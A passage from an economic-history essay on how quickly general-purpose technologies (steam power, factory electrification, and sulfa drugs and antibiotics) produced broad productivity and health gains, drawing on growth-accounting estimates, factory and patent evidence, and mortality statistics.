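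This obstacle persisted even though only 2% of the mills working in 1880 had existed in 1850. Steam engines were expensive to buy and maintain, so many small new mills still chose water and then found it hard to switch when they grew. In a model that Hornbeck and colleagues fitted to the data, 30% of mills use steam by 1854 if switching is free, and only by 1877 if it is impossible. Actual adoption was roughly midway between the two. These mills were American, so they are not direct evidence about Lancashire, but they show how a long delay can persist even when most of the firms in an industry are young.

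Water power seems to have helped steam spread in Scotland. Hinrichs (2026), in *Leapfrogging or Path Dependence?*, matched more than 1,200 water mills on a military map of 1747–55 to later records of their parishes. For every six extra water mills a parish had in 1755, it had about one extra steam engine outside the coal mines by 1800. Each extra mill was also associated with about 8% more population growth by 1891, and most of the effect appeared between the 1820s and the 1840s, as steam spread. Owners often bought their first engine to keep a mill going when the river was low, and some used it to pump water back to the millpond.

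Hinrichs used local water flow and farmland to predict where mills would stand, which reduces the risk that they went to places that were going to prosper anyway, but population is still an indirect measure of growth. The Scottish and American results disagree about which places gained most from steam, perhaps partly because Scottish textile mills needed more power than American village flour mills. The Scottish evidence also helps to explain why steam's early contribution was small, since an engine that only supplements a water wheel in a dry summer saves much less than one that makes a new industry possible.

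### Effects that growth accounting misses

Crafts's estimates include the gains to people who owned steam engines or bought steam power. They leave out *spillovers*, gains in other work that nobody paid the engine's owner for, such as a better loom that an inventor designed because steady power was available. This omission is serious for a general-purpose technology, because steam's estimated contribution to growth could be small even if steam had set off much invention in other industries.

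The best evidence is that steam power did not set off invention in other industries before 1850. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann looked for such effects in textiles, where they were most likely, and found that inventors had first developed all the major advances for other sources of power. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, patented in the same year as Watt's engine, was known as the water frame. Von Tunzelmann thought that any important links between steam and textile invention came only between 1847 and 1860. He also estimated that without Watt's improved engine, national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower.

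For steam to account for half of the growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, its spillovers would have to be almost seven times as large as the direct contribution that Crafts measured. Nothing in von Tunzelmann's evidence suggests spillovers close to that size.

Spillovers after 1850 may have been much larger. The usual example is the engine that the American George Corliss developed around 1850, which had better valves, used less fuel and ran smoothly even when the load changed. In *A General-Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2004) collected data on where American firms installed Corliss engines and waterwheels. They argue that the Corliss engine let factories move from riverside sites to cities, where they could be larger and close to workers, suppliers and customers. The price of steam power would not reflect the gains from being in a city.

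This is good evidence that an improved engine could change where people worked, but weaker evidence that it led to new inventions. In the working paper that preceded the article, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg reported that they had looked hard for cases in which the Corliss engine prompted improvements in particular industries and found no compelling ones. Factories gained from better steam power, but this doesn't mean that there was a burst of new applications.

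Hornbeck and colleagues also find spillovers, but more local ones. After 1850, mills in American counties with little water power adopted steam sooner than mills elsewhere, and their revenue grew faster. The difference in growth was about twice what the mills' own gains from steam could explain. They attribute the rest to nearby mills sharing knowledge of steam engines. They infer this from growth that their model can't otherwise explain, so any other advantage of those counties that they failed to control for would look the same.

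Crafts expects that counting spillovers would raise steam's contribution mostly after 1850, which would make the late peak higher but no earlier. The Corliss evidence fits this, since the first Corliss engine in Britain dates from 1861. Growth accounting cannot estimate how Britain would have grown without steam because, as Crafts notes, that depends on what people would have invested in instead.

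### Steamships and railways

Steamships are the clearest example of a use of steam power that depended on better engines. A ship must carry its own fuel, so every ton of coal takes the place of a ton of cargo. Marine engines burned 10 lb of coal per horsepower-hour in the early 19th century and 1.25 lb by 1914. For a 15-day crossing, a 500-horsepower ship would have needed about 800 tons of coal with the early engine and about 100 with the later one. A steamship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but as late as 1870 voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were unprofitable. By the 1890s steamships could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East. Inventors already knew how to put a steam engine in a ship, but the use of steamships spread gradually because it depended on the slow fall in coal use and, by the 1880s, on cheap steel for lighter hulls.

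Railways spread much faster than steam engines in mills and mines. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s the main trunk routes were in place and about 7,000 miles of track were open, more than a third of the 20,000 or so that Britain eventually had. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year between 1830 and 1850, while steam horsepower per worker in mills and mines grew by 4.2%. In those two decades railways supplied four fifths of steam's contribution to growth.

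Railway building came in a burst, but it only partly fits the idea of an application burst, because the railway was a single use that began 61 years after Watt's patent. A locomotive has to move its own engine and boiler, so Watt's heavy low-pressure design was unsuitable, and builders had to wait for compact high-pressure engines. Once they had these and good iron rails, the railway spread quickly. Whether this was a rapid success or one fast application after sixty years of delay depends on whether the locomotive counts as a discovery in its own right.

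The benefits of railways also came later than the track itself. Railways added 0.16 percentage points to yearly growth in 1830–50, but 0.14 of that came from capital deepening, the money that investors put into the lines. Fogel argued that capital deepening should not count as a gain from a new technology, because investors could have earned the same return elsewhere. On that view, railways contributed only 0.02 points before 1850 and 0.14 in 1850–70, as trains became faster and heavier and ran closer together. Traffic rose from about 60 million train miles a year in the early 1850s to 200 million by the mid-1870s and just over 400 million by 1910. The historian G. R. Hawke found that the early railways had little effect on where firms located, since canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to become industrial centres.

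Counting the time that passengers saved makes the delay look even longer. *Time is money* (Leunig 2005) cut Hawke's estimate of passengers' savings by two thirds, partly because third-class passengers would otherwise have walked and so saved no coach fare. The value of the time saved was small at first, but by 1912 it was three times the saving on fares. The published article put the total social saving for passengers at 14% of national income in 1912, or 6% after allowing for the many journeys that people would not have made without trains. National income largely misses the gain to leisure travellers because, as Leunig points out elsewhere, the hours they save don't appear in any accounts. By Leunig's estimates, the railways' greatest benefit to passengers came some eighty years after the first major line opened, when ordinary people who had once walked could afford to go by train.

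## Electric power in American factories

Steam's contribution to British growth peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Electricity changed American factories faster, but about forty years still passed between the first power stations and the large rise in factory productivity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a paper by the economic historian Paul David, made this delay famous. Economists at the time could not understand why productivity was growing so slowly while companies were buying so many computers, and David replied that something similar had happened with electricity. New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s, but in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a History News Network article about the paper.

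David argued that a technology of this kind needs many other changes before it yields its benefits. David (2000) defended the argument ten years later in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, listing new buildings, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits of mind, which he thought typically take decades to put in place. For electricity, the most important change was a new kind of factory.

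### From one big motor to many small ones

In a factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, draws on reports by engineers and factory owners of the period to describe this system. The engine turned steel or iron "line shafts", about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the full length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this meant moving the work back and forth across the building.

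Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and electric motors probably first drove factory machines the following year. At first, owners put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Its electricity came from a dam upriver, so the mill could now use cheap water power from some distance away, but work inside went on as before. Large factories without such a source usually found steam cheaper. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, notes that electricity could hardly compete with established steam engines on energy costs, and that early supporters of the motor hoped it would revive small workshops instead.

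In the 1890s engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called *group drive*. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting. Workers could stop one group while the others ran, and factories that adopted group drive typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel for power was only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so this saving reduced total costs by less than 1%. Owners benefited more from being able to put related machines together in one department and build wings in any direction.

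The next step was *unit drive*, which gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as shared motors, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor had to handle only the average load of its group. But factories could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and overhead cranes could move through the space that shafts and belts had filled. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, said that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. His figures came from manufacturers who chose to report their experience, so they probably describe the more successful cases.

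Unit drive also changed the buildings. Steam-powered factories had many floors stacked around the central engine, but a factory with wires could spread out on one level. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that these single-storey plants could have lighter walls, which no longer had to support heavy shafting, and that materials moved through them faster and more reliably. Redesign therefore brought much larger gains than a new source of power. Energy was a tiny part of costs, whereas moving materials took over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 estimate that Damron (2025) cites in *Gains from Factory Electrification*.

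In the language of the economic models, the redesigned factory was the complementary invention that electricity needed. The redesign was partly a matter of layout and management, so no electrical engineer could have done it alone.

### Why the redesign took so long

In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in American factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utility companies, which had adopted the steam turbine and alternating current for long-distance transmission. According to David and Wright, the real price of power fell substantially only after 1914–17, when regional utilities under state regulation were replacing small local ones.

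Machine makers also had to change their products. Most machine tools were still built for belts in 1901, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Many owners had no reason to scrap a factory that worked. One shoe factory in Maine kept turning its old shafts with an electric motor until 1962. In the 1920s, an investment boom gave many firms the chance to build new plants around unit drive.

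The figures Devine compiled show how the spread of motors and the growth of productivity differed in timing. The productivity columns below are recalculated so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
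| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose by at least 20 percentage points in each of the three decades to 1929, but output per hour rose by only 12% to 14% in each of the first two decades and by 72% in the third. American factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work and 8% more capital.

### What else happened in the 1920s

David and Wright calculate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. To find out whether one general cause was at work, they used the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that is like yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and growth that is like mushrooms, which spring up here and there for unrelated reasons. Productivity growth in the 1920s was like yeast, speeding up in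 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. The exception, transport equipment, failed to speed up only because it had done exceptionally well in the previous decade.

Other changes also affected every industry. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States, but war and then new laws stopped them. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour, whatever powered their machines. Ford's assembly line was also spreading, along with mechanical ways of handling materials that did not always need electricity. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of two largely independent developments, electrification and the change in the labour market.

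The timing of Britain's productivity growth supports David's argument about cheap power. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year in 1873–1913 and by 1.9% a year in 1924–37, and output per unit of capital rose in every group of industries after 1924. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, and its manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. But the size of a surge depends on much more than the technology. By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, yet their surge had been far weaker. David and Wright think that American managers had more practice at coping with high wages and that American high schools supplied more workers who could learn new routines.

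### Evidence from individual factories

National totals can't show whether the factories that adopted electricity were the ones that improved. Damron tested this with reports that North Carolina's labour department collected from 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of these mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Well-run mills might have been both more productive and quicker to buy motors, so Damron compared each mill with itself before and after electrification, and with other mills in the same years. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%.

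Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 11% more productive than mills without it, but those that combined it with steam or water were only about 3% more productive, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that the gain came from reorganising the whole factory. But the comparison is between different mills, and the fully electric ones may have been newer or better in other ways.

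By a rough calculation, the switch to electric motors by itself explains little of the productivity surge of the 1920s. Motors' share of factory drive rose by 25 percentage points over the decade. If the factories that switched became 9% more productive, this raised productivity in manufacturing as a whole by about 2%, but total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by more than 60%. In other industries, Damron found that output per worker rose by about 25% in factories that electrified, but even a gain of that size would add only about 6%. Either most of the benefit came when factories that already had motors switched to unit drive and reorganised, as David's argument requires, or much of the surge had other causes. Damron's records don't distinguish group drive from unit drive, so they can't settle the question.

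Access to power and money also affected who adopted electricity. Outside textiles, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have it, while those 30 to 70 km away were no more likely than factories farther off. Companies with more capital adopted it more often. Of the 136 cotton mills that started up after 1919, only 19 lacked electricity, and five of those were in towns with no electrified mill.

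Martin Fiszbein, Jeanne Lafortune, Ethan Lewis and José Tessada tested the effect of local power in *Powering Up Productivity* (2022), using totals for each industry in each city. Their main result, according to Damron, is that industries using a lot of energy became more productive and more capital-intensive if they were near hydroelectric plants. This comparison is useful because a river's ability to provide cheap power does not depend on how well local factories are run. But city totals cannot show whether existing factories improved or better ones replaced them.

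### How general was electricity?

David assumes that electricity was a general discovery. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) cast doubt on this by comparing electrical patents of the 1920s with patents for chemicals and in other fields. Researchers usually measure a patent's generality by how widely the later patents that cite it are spread across fields. They square each field's share of the citations, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1. A patent cited from only one field scores 0, and one cited equally from five fields scores 0.8.

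Bekar and colleagues' point about what patents leave uncited weakens the test, and so do the patents' dates. By the 1920s, companies had been generating and distributing power for forty years, so most electrical patents were for refinements, which were likely to be narrower than the original discovery. Citations would also miss the rearrangement of factory floors, because a better layout rarely leads to a patent.

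*Crossover Inventions And Knowledge Diffusion Of General Purpose Technologies*, a 2008 National Bureau of Economic Research paper, studies inventions that used electrical technology in other industries in the late 19th century. Contact with the electrical industry had little effect on where these inventions appeared or on how quickly and how much their inventors produced. It mattered more whether inventors had suitable skills and worked in places where people were also inventing many other things. If so, a general discovery does not produce applications in other industries by itself, and how quickly they come depends on how much other inventive work is already under way. However, the paper covers the years before power became cheap and is about who found applications and where, so it is weak evidence on whether they came in a burst.

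### Electricity compared with steam

*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) measured electricity's contribution to American growth with much the same method Crafts used for steam in Britain. The table groups Crafts's estimates by source.

| Percentage points added to yearly growth | Steam, Britain, 1830–60 | Electricity, US, 1899–1929 | Electricity, US, 1919–29 |
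|---|---|---|---|
| More equipment | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Higher productivity in making equipment and supplying power or transport | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Spillovers | not counted | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Electricity contributed more to growth than steam did, and sooner after its introduction. The steam figures start 61 years after Watt's patent, while the electricity figures start 17 years after Edison began selling power. Counting spillovers from steam would not reverse the result, because even if steam had caused all the productivity growth in cotton textiles between 1830 and 1860, that would add only about 0.2 points to its contribution. As a share of growth in output per person, the two are much closer, at 24% for steam in 1830–60 and 28% for electricity in 1899–1929.

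The burst in the 1920s comes entirely from the spillovers. Without them, electricity contributed 0.28 points a year in the last decade, less than its average of 0.36 over the whole period. Crafts took the spillover figure from David and Wright, who found that productivity growth increased more in industries that adopted unit drive more widely. Their comparison implies that unit drive accounted for 2.4 of the 5.3 points of yearly productivity growth in manufacturing. Since manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, this comes to about 0.7 points for the country. But industries that were installing unit drive were probably also building new plants and hiring differently, so some of the growth attributed to electricity may have come from those changes.

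Other estimates of electricity's share are similar. Damron reports that David, in a 1990 paper, and Gerben Bakker, Crafts and Pieter Woltjer, in a later study, estimated that electricity accounted for a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929. On these estimates, at least half of the growth had other causes.

### Delayed burst or gradual change?

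David describes a delayed burst, which came once utilities, machine makers and factory designers had all done their part. The same history can also be read as decades of gradual change. Motors certainly spread gradually. Electric light also developed gradually, through a cluster of linked innovations, according to van der Kooij (2016) in *How did the General Purpose Technology 'Electricity' contribute to the Second Industrial Revolution*. Inventors had experimented with glowing wires for much of the 19th century before Edison's lamp, and others then improved the lamp with tungsten filaments and argon gas. Electricity also reached different parts of the economy at very different times. In 1930, motors drove almost 80% of factory machinery, but only 10% of American farms had electricity.

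The case for a delayed burst is weakest on when unit drive became common. Nobody collected national figures on which kind of drive factories used, so Devine inferred from engineers' debates, textbooks and the growth of utilities that unit drive became the most common kind only after the First World War. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many purposes.

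Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919. In the 1920s it rose in all but two of seventeen major industry groups, and it rose more where electrification had gone further. Factory redesign explains this rapid, widespread change more convincingly than the steady spread of motors does. But the burst was in productivity, and it came some forty years after the discovery, with help from high wages and an investment boom. It is good evidence for uneven growth within manufacturing, but it does little to show that a general discovery quickly sets off a rush of applications.

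Crafts doubts that there was much delay in computers' effect on growth, which David's analogy was meant to explain. He estimates that information technology added 0.69 points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990, when economists were complaining that they could not see its effects. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody has done for electrical equipment. Correcting for this difference would lower the figure to about 0.5, still close to electricity's average for 1899–1929. Crafts concludes that economists had expected too much too soon. Electricity also contributed to growth sooner than David's account implies. Crafts puts its contribution at about 0.35 points a year even between 1899 and 1919, although his method probably overstates it for those early years.

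Others had already argued that computers were too small a part of the economy to make much difference. David replied that this might be true but did not explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed while computers were spreading. He and Wright noted that by the late 1980s computers had spread about as far through the American economy as electric power had through its factories around 1900, but warned that the resemblance could be a coincidence and did not guarantee a surge. Later adopters may also move faster, as British factories did in the 1930s. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and computing all had large effects on productivity after a lag, but calls the lag substantial only for steam and electricity.

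## Sulfa drugs, antibiotics and later drug classes

Steam and electricity took decades to produce large benefits. A drug class that works against many diseases should be the kind of general discovery most likely to set off a quick burst of applications, because doctors can use a new drug in existing hospitals. The sulfa drugs and the antibiotics that followed are the usual examples.

### From a red dye to thousands of compounds

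In 1935 Gerhard Domagk, a pathologist at the German company Bayer, reported that a red dye called Prontosil cured mice of streptococcal infections. Later that year researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris found that the body breaks Prontosil down into a simpler compound, sulfanilamide, which fights the infection. A chemist in Vienna had described sulfanilamide in 1908 and the patent on it had expired, so any company could sell it, and any chemist could attach new groups of atoms to it and test the result.

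Chemists had made more than 5,000 sulfa variants by the mid-1940s, though only about twenty became useful medicines. Sulfapyridine, which works against pneumonia, appeared in 1938, and sulfathiazole and sulfadiazine followed within about three years. Sulfa drugs work against many kinds of bacteria because these bacteria have to make their own folic acid, and the drugs block a step in making it. People get folic acid from food, so the drugs do them much less harm.

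The speed of the burst depends on when one starts counting. Sulfa drugs were widely used in the United States about two years after Domagk's report, but almost thirty years after sulfanilamide was first described. The longer delay occurred because nobody had thought of testing sulfanilamide on infected animals. Weak regulation also helped the drugs spread quickly. Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it only after an American company killed more than 100 people in 1937 by selling sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous liquid.

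### New drugs from side effects

Sulfanilamide also led to treatments for diseases not caused by bacteria. Doctors noticed that it made patients' urine alkaline. In 1940 researchers in Cambridge found that this happened because the drug blocks carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme the kidneys use to hold on to sodium. When the kidneys lose sodium they lose water too, so in 1949 the Boston physician William Schwartz tried large doses on patients swollen from heart failure. The treatment worked but was too toxic to continue. Chemists at the American company Merck, looking for a better compound of this kind, found chlorothiazide, which went on sale in 1958 and became a standard drug for high blood pressure.

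The diabetes drugs began with an accidental discovery in Montpellier in 1942. Marcel Janbon was treating typhoid patients with a new sulfonamide when some developed dangerously low blood sugar. Auguste Loubatières, a physiologist in the same city, showed that the compound makes the pancreas release insulin. Two related drugs, carbutamide and tolbutamide, were on sale as diabetes tablets by the mid-1950s.

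These uses are good evidence that sulfanilamide was a general discovery, but they reached patients only 13 to 20 years after doctors saw the side effects. Each needed an observation that nobody could have planned and knowledge of physiology that had little to do with infection. The sulfa drugs produced a rush of treatments for infections within about five years and a slower series of other drugs over the next twenty.

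### Searching the soil

Penicillin took longer to reach patients. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it was so hard to produce that the first patient received it only in February 1941. According to *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in technology, doctors used half of the American supply on one patient in March 1942. Three years later, American factories were making more than 646 billion units a year.

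Penicillin came from a mould that happened to land on a dish. The microbiologist Selman Waksman, at Rutgers University in New Jersey, developed a routine for finding other microbes that kill bacteria. His laboratory spread soil on plates of jelly, picked out the microbes that grew, and put each one next to disease-causing bacteria. A clear ring around a microbe meant that it made something that killed the bacteria. In 1943 Waksman's student Albert Schatz used this method to find streptomycin, which, unlike penicillin and the sulfa drugs, worked against tuberculosis. Like the breeding of hybrid corn, which Griliches called a method of inventing, soil screening was useful mainly for the discoveries it made possible. Companies could copy it without any theory of which microbes to look for.

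An antibiotic class is a family of drugs with a similar chemical structure, such as the penicillins. Lists differ on what counts as a separate class and on some of the dates, but a count by the decade in which doctors first used each class comes out roughly like this:

| Decade | New classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 1 | Salvarsan, an arsenic compound |
| 1920s | 0 | |
| 1930s | 1 | sulfonamides |
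| 1940s | 8 | penicillins, tetracyclines |
| 1950s | 6 | macrolides, glycopeptides |
| 1960s | 13 | cephalosporins, quinolones |
| 1970s | 1 | phosphonates |
| 1980s | 3 | carbapenems, monobactams |
| 1990s | 0 | |
| 2000s | 3 | oxazolidinones, lipopeptides |
| 2010s | 2 | diarylquinolines |

Our World in Data likewise places almost two thirds of all classes between the early 1940s and the mid-1960s. It also notes that some classes, including the tetracyclines, reached patients in the year of their discovery. The numbers in the table have a mean of about 3.5 per decade and a variance of about 16, nearly five times the mean. Because most of these drugs came from the same few methods, this strong overdispersion isn't evidence that unrelated discoveries cluster. The drugs belong to an application burst that lasted about 25 years.

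Discoveries of new antibiotics slowed before their introduction into medicine did. According to *Antibiotics*, a history published by the John Innes Centre in England, discoveries of natural antibiotics peaked in the mid-1950s. A timeline by ReAct, a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, dates the cephalosporins to 1948, while the table lists them under the 1960s. The last class on the timeline, the lipopeptides, dates from 1987, but doctors first used it in 2003. So the small recovery after 2000 came mostly from old discoveries, although the diarylquinolines, a class of tuberculosis drugs, are more recent.

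Screening soil microbes turned up new antibiotics quickly at first and then rarely, because some antibiotics are far more common in soil than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are six to find, and that one microbe in 10 makes the most common, one in 100 the next, and so on to one in a million. A laboratory that tests 10,000 microbes a year should find three or four of them in the first year. In the next nine years it should find only one more, and by then it will have found the most common one about 10,000 times. Companies testing similar soils ran into this problem at about the same time. Each new antibiotic also had to be better than the ones doctors already had.

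Song, in *The History of Antimicrobial Drug Development and the Current Situation*, dates the slowdown in new antibiotic classes to the late 1960s and points out that chemists produced many antibiotics by modifying existing ones. In the terms of innovation studies, radical innovation slowed while incremental innovation continued. Some of the incremental work only made up for resistance, since an antibiotic, unlike a steam engine, may eventually stop working because many people use it. *Natural product inspired antibiotics approved for human use*, a 2026 review, describes virtually all the older classes as heavily compromised by resistance.

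### Deaths from treatable infections

New drugs could arrive in a burst without saving many lives, so death records are a separate test. Sulfa drugs suit this test because American doctors used them widely from 1937, years before most civilians could get penicillin in the mid-1940s. In *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (2010), the economists Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith used this gap to separate the effect of sulfa drugs from that of later antibiotics.

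They looked for a change in the trend of deaths from each treatable disease and compared these diseases with infections that sulfa drugs could not cure, such as tuberculosis. This comparison removes the effect of general improvements in health. If deaths from a treatable disease fall by 50% while deaths from tuberculosis fall by 30%, then 50 deaths remain for every 100 before, where 70 would have been expected without the drug. The drug's estimated effect is therefore a fall of about 29%.

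Jayachandran and colleagues estimated that between 1937 and 1943 sulfa drugs reduced deaths from scarlet fever by 52% to 65%, maternal deaths by 24% to 36%, and pneumonia deaths by 17% to 32%. These are large effects for six years. The estimate for maternal deaths is the least secure, because childbirth was becoming safer for other reasons that a comparison with tuberculosis would miss. In *Mortality in the United States, 1900-1950*, the government statistician Gordon attributes the rapid fall in maternal deaths after 1936 partly to medical committees on the problem and to better control of bleeding.

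Gordon's figures show an abrupt fall in deaths from influenza and pneumonia. From 1900 to 1937 the death rate from the two diseases fluctuated widely but never fell below 95.7 per 100,000 people, and its median for 1932–37 was 104.2. It dropped to 80.4 in 1938 and to 31.3 by 1950. Influenza varies a great deal, so the 1938 drop alone might have been luck, but luck doesn't explain twelve more years of decline.

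Before sulfa drugs, up to 15% of patients with erysipelas, a skin infection, died of it, and afterwards about 2% did, according to Shlaes and Bradford (2018) in *Antibiotics—From There to Where?* Access was uneven, and Jayachandran and colleagues found that white Americans benefited more than Black Americans. Clarke and co-authors studied the drugs' long-run effects and conclude that the economic gains from better health in early life depended on the opportunities people had later.

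Infectious diseases as a whole also declined faster. In *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States During the 20th Century* (1999), Armstrong, Conn and Pinner divided the record into periods:

| Period | Deaths per 100,000 people, start and end | Average yearly fall | Yearly fall in deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–37 | 797 to 283 | 2.8% | 14 |
| 1937–52 | 283 to 75 | 8.2% | 14 |
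| 1952–80 | 75 to 36 | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The last column is simple division, and it explains a disagreement about the same data. *Precision public health to inhibit the contagion of disease* includes a graph of American deaths from infection whose slope, according to its caption, did not change when the new drugs arrived. That is correct on a linear scale, because deaths fell by about 14 per 100,000 a year both before and after 1937, but the annual percentage decline almost tripled.

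Percentage declines are a better guide here than absolute ones, because clean water and better food had already removed the deaths that were easiest to prevent, and the same yearly drop in the number of deaths is harder to sustain as fewer remain. If the death rate had kept falling at its earlier pace of 2.8% a year, it would have been about 185 per 100,000 in 1952 instead of 75. Drugs probably account for much of that difference, but vaccines, rising incomes and wartime health programmes may account for some.

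### The evidence against a jump

The best-known argument that medicine made little difference to the fall in death rates comes from *The Questionable Contribution of Medical Measures to the Decline of Mortality* (McKinlay and McKinlay, 1977). McKinlay and McKinlay found that the American death rate, adjusted for changes in age and sex, fell by 69% between 1900 and 1973, and that 92% of that fall came before 1950. For ten infectious diseases, they also compared the date of the first effective drug or vaccine with the course of the death rate. Tuberculosis, typhoid, measles and scarlet fever had nearly stopped killing people before these drugs and vaccines came.

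The McKinlays estimated the most that medicine could have contributed by taking the five diseases whose decline after treatment looked substantial and crediting treatment with all of that later decline. Pneumonia, for example, accounted for 11.7% of the total fall in mortality, and 17.2% of the fall in pneumonia came after 1935, the date they used for sulfa drugs, which gives about 2% of the total. All five diseases together came to 3.5%.

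This argument has lasted, and Kindig (2020) remarks that readers might mistake one of its conclusions for a sentence from recent research. It is strong evidence about what caused the decline as a whole, but weak evidence about whether drugs changed its speed. The McKinlays fitted their trend lines to nine or ten points spread over 73 years, and they admit that so few points might hide a change of direction. Gordon's yearly figures show the drop in 1938, which such widely spaced points can easily miss. The McKinlays' ten diseases also exclude infections after childbirth, syphilis and erysipelas, all of which the new drugs could treat, so their figure of 3.5% is not an upper limit on what medicine achieved.

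Correcting for these problems would still not make drugs the main cause. Even if they caused the whole gap between 185 and 75 deaths per 100,000 in 1952, that would be only about 9% of the fall in total mortality that the McKinlays measured. Jayachandran and colleagues estimate that sulfa drugs cut total deaths by 2% to 3% and added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy, while American life expectancy rose by 29.2 years over the century, according to the CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*. The 23 years that *Antibiotics* credits the drugs with adding to the average human lifespan can't be right for the United States, where two thirds of the fall in deaths from infection came before 1937.

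AI Impacts looked for a sudden break in trend rather than a cause, defining a break as a single advance that brings at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none when penicillin came into use against syphilis. The largest departure from trend in American syphilis deaths equaled five years of progress. It came around 1940, before penicillin was available, and may be partly due to a national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the largest change in any one year equaled only four years of progress, and the data begin just three years before penicillin was mass-produced.

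Syphilis deaths are a poor measure of sudden progress in treatment, because the disease often kills people decades after they catch it. Curing new patients in 1944 prevented many deaths that would have come in the 1960s. AI Impacts also compared cure rates. The older treatment, about a year of arsenic and bismuth injections, cured more than 90% of the patients who finished it, and early penicillin did no better. But the older drugs were toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full course. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish. The share of all patients cured therefore rose about fourfold, from roughly 23% to 85%. AI Impacts still doubts that this was a discontinuity, because the arsenic drug Salvarsan had already been an enormous advance over mercury in 1910.

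### A faster decline without a jump

AI Impacts and Jayachandran and colleagues can both be right, because deaths can start falling faster without dropping suddenly. When the annual decline rises from 2.8% to 8.2%, each year brings about three years of progress at the old rate, well short of the ten-year threshold. A test for sudden jumps therefore misses the acceleration, even though after fifteen years the country has made about 45 years' worth of progress and is 30 years ahead of the old trend.

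The McKinlays' result differs mainly because they measured total mortality, not deaths from the treated diseases. A drug that halves deaths from a disease responsible for 4% of all deaths reduces total mortality by 2%. Such a drug is revolutionary for patients with that disease, but its effect is hard to see in national statistics. Gordon made the same distinction in 1953, calling the new treatments a major event in the history of medicine while noting that their immediate effect on the total death rate was not very great.

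Deaths from treatable diseases are the more relevant measure for the claim about bursts, since they show what happened where people could apply the discovery. They support a moderate burst of applications, with many uses within a few years and a death rate that fell about three times as fast for fifteen years. They give much less support to the idea that one discovery transformed the health of a whole country, because most of the improvement had begun earlier and had other causes.

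### GLP-1 drugs

The drugs that imitate the hormone GLP-1 are the clearest recent case of one drug class with many uses. The gut releases GLP-1 after a meal. The hormone prompts the pancreas to release insulin when blood sugar is high, slows the emptying of the stomach and reduces appetite. Researchers identified it in the 1980s and by 1987 had shown that it raises insulin in people. But the body destroys the natural hormone within minutes, which made it hard to use as a drug.

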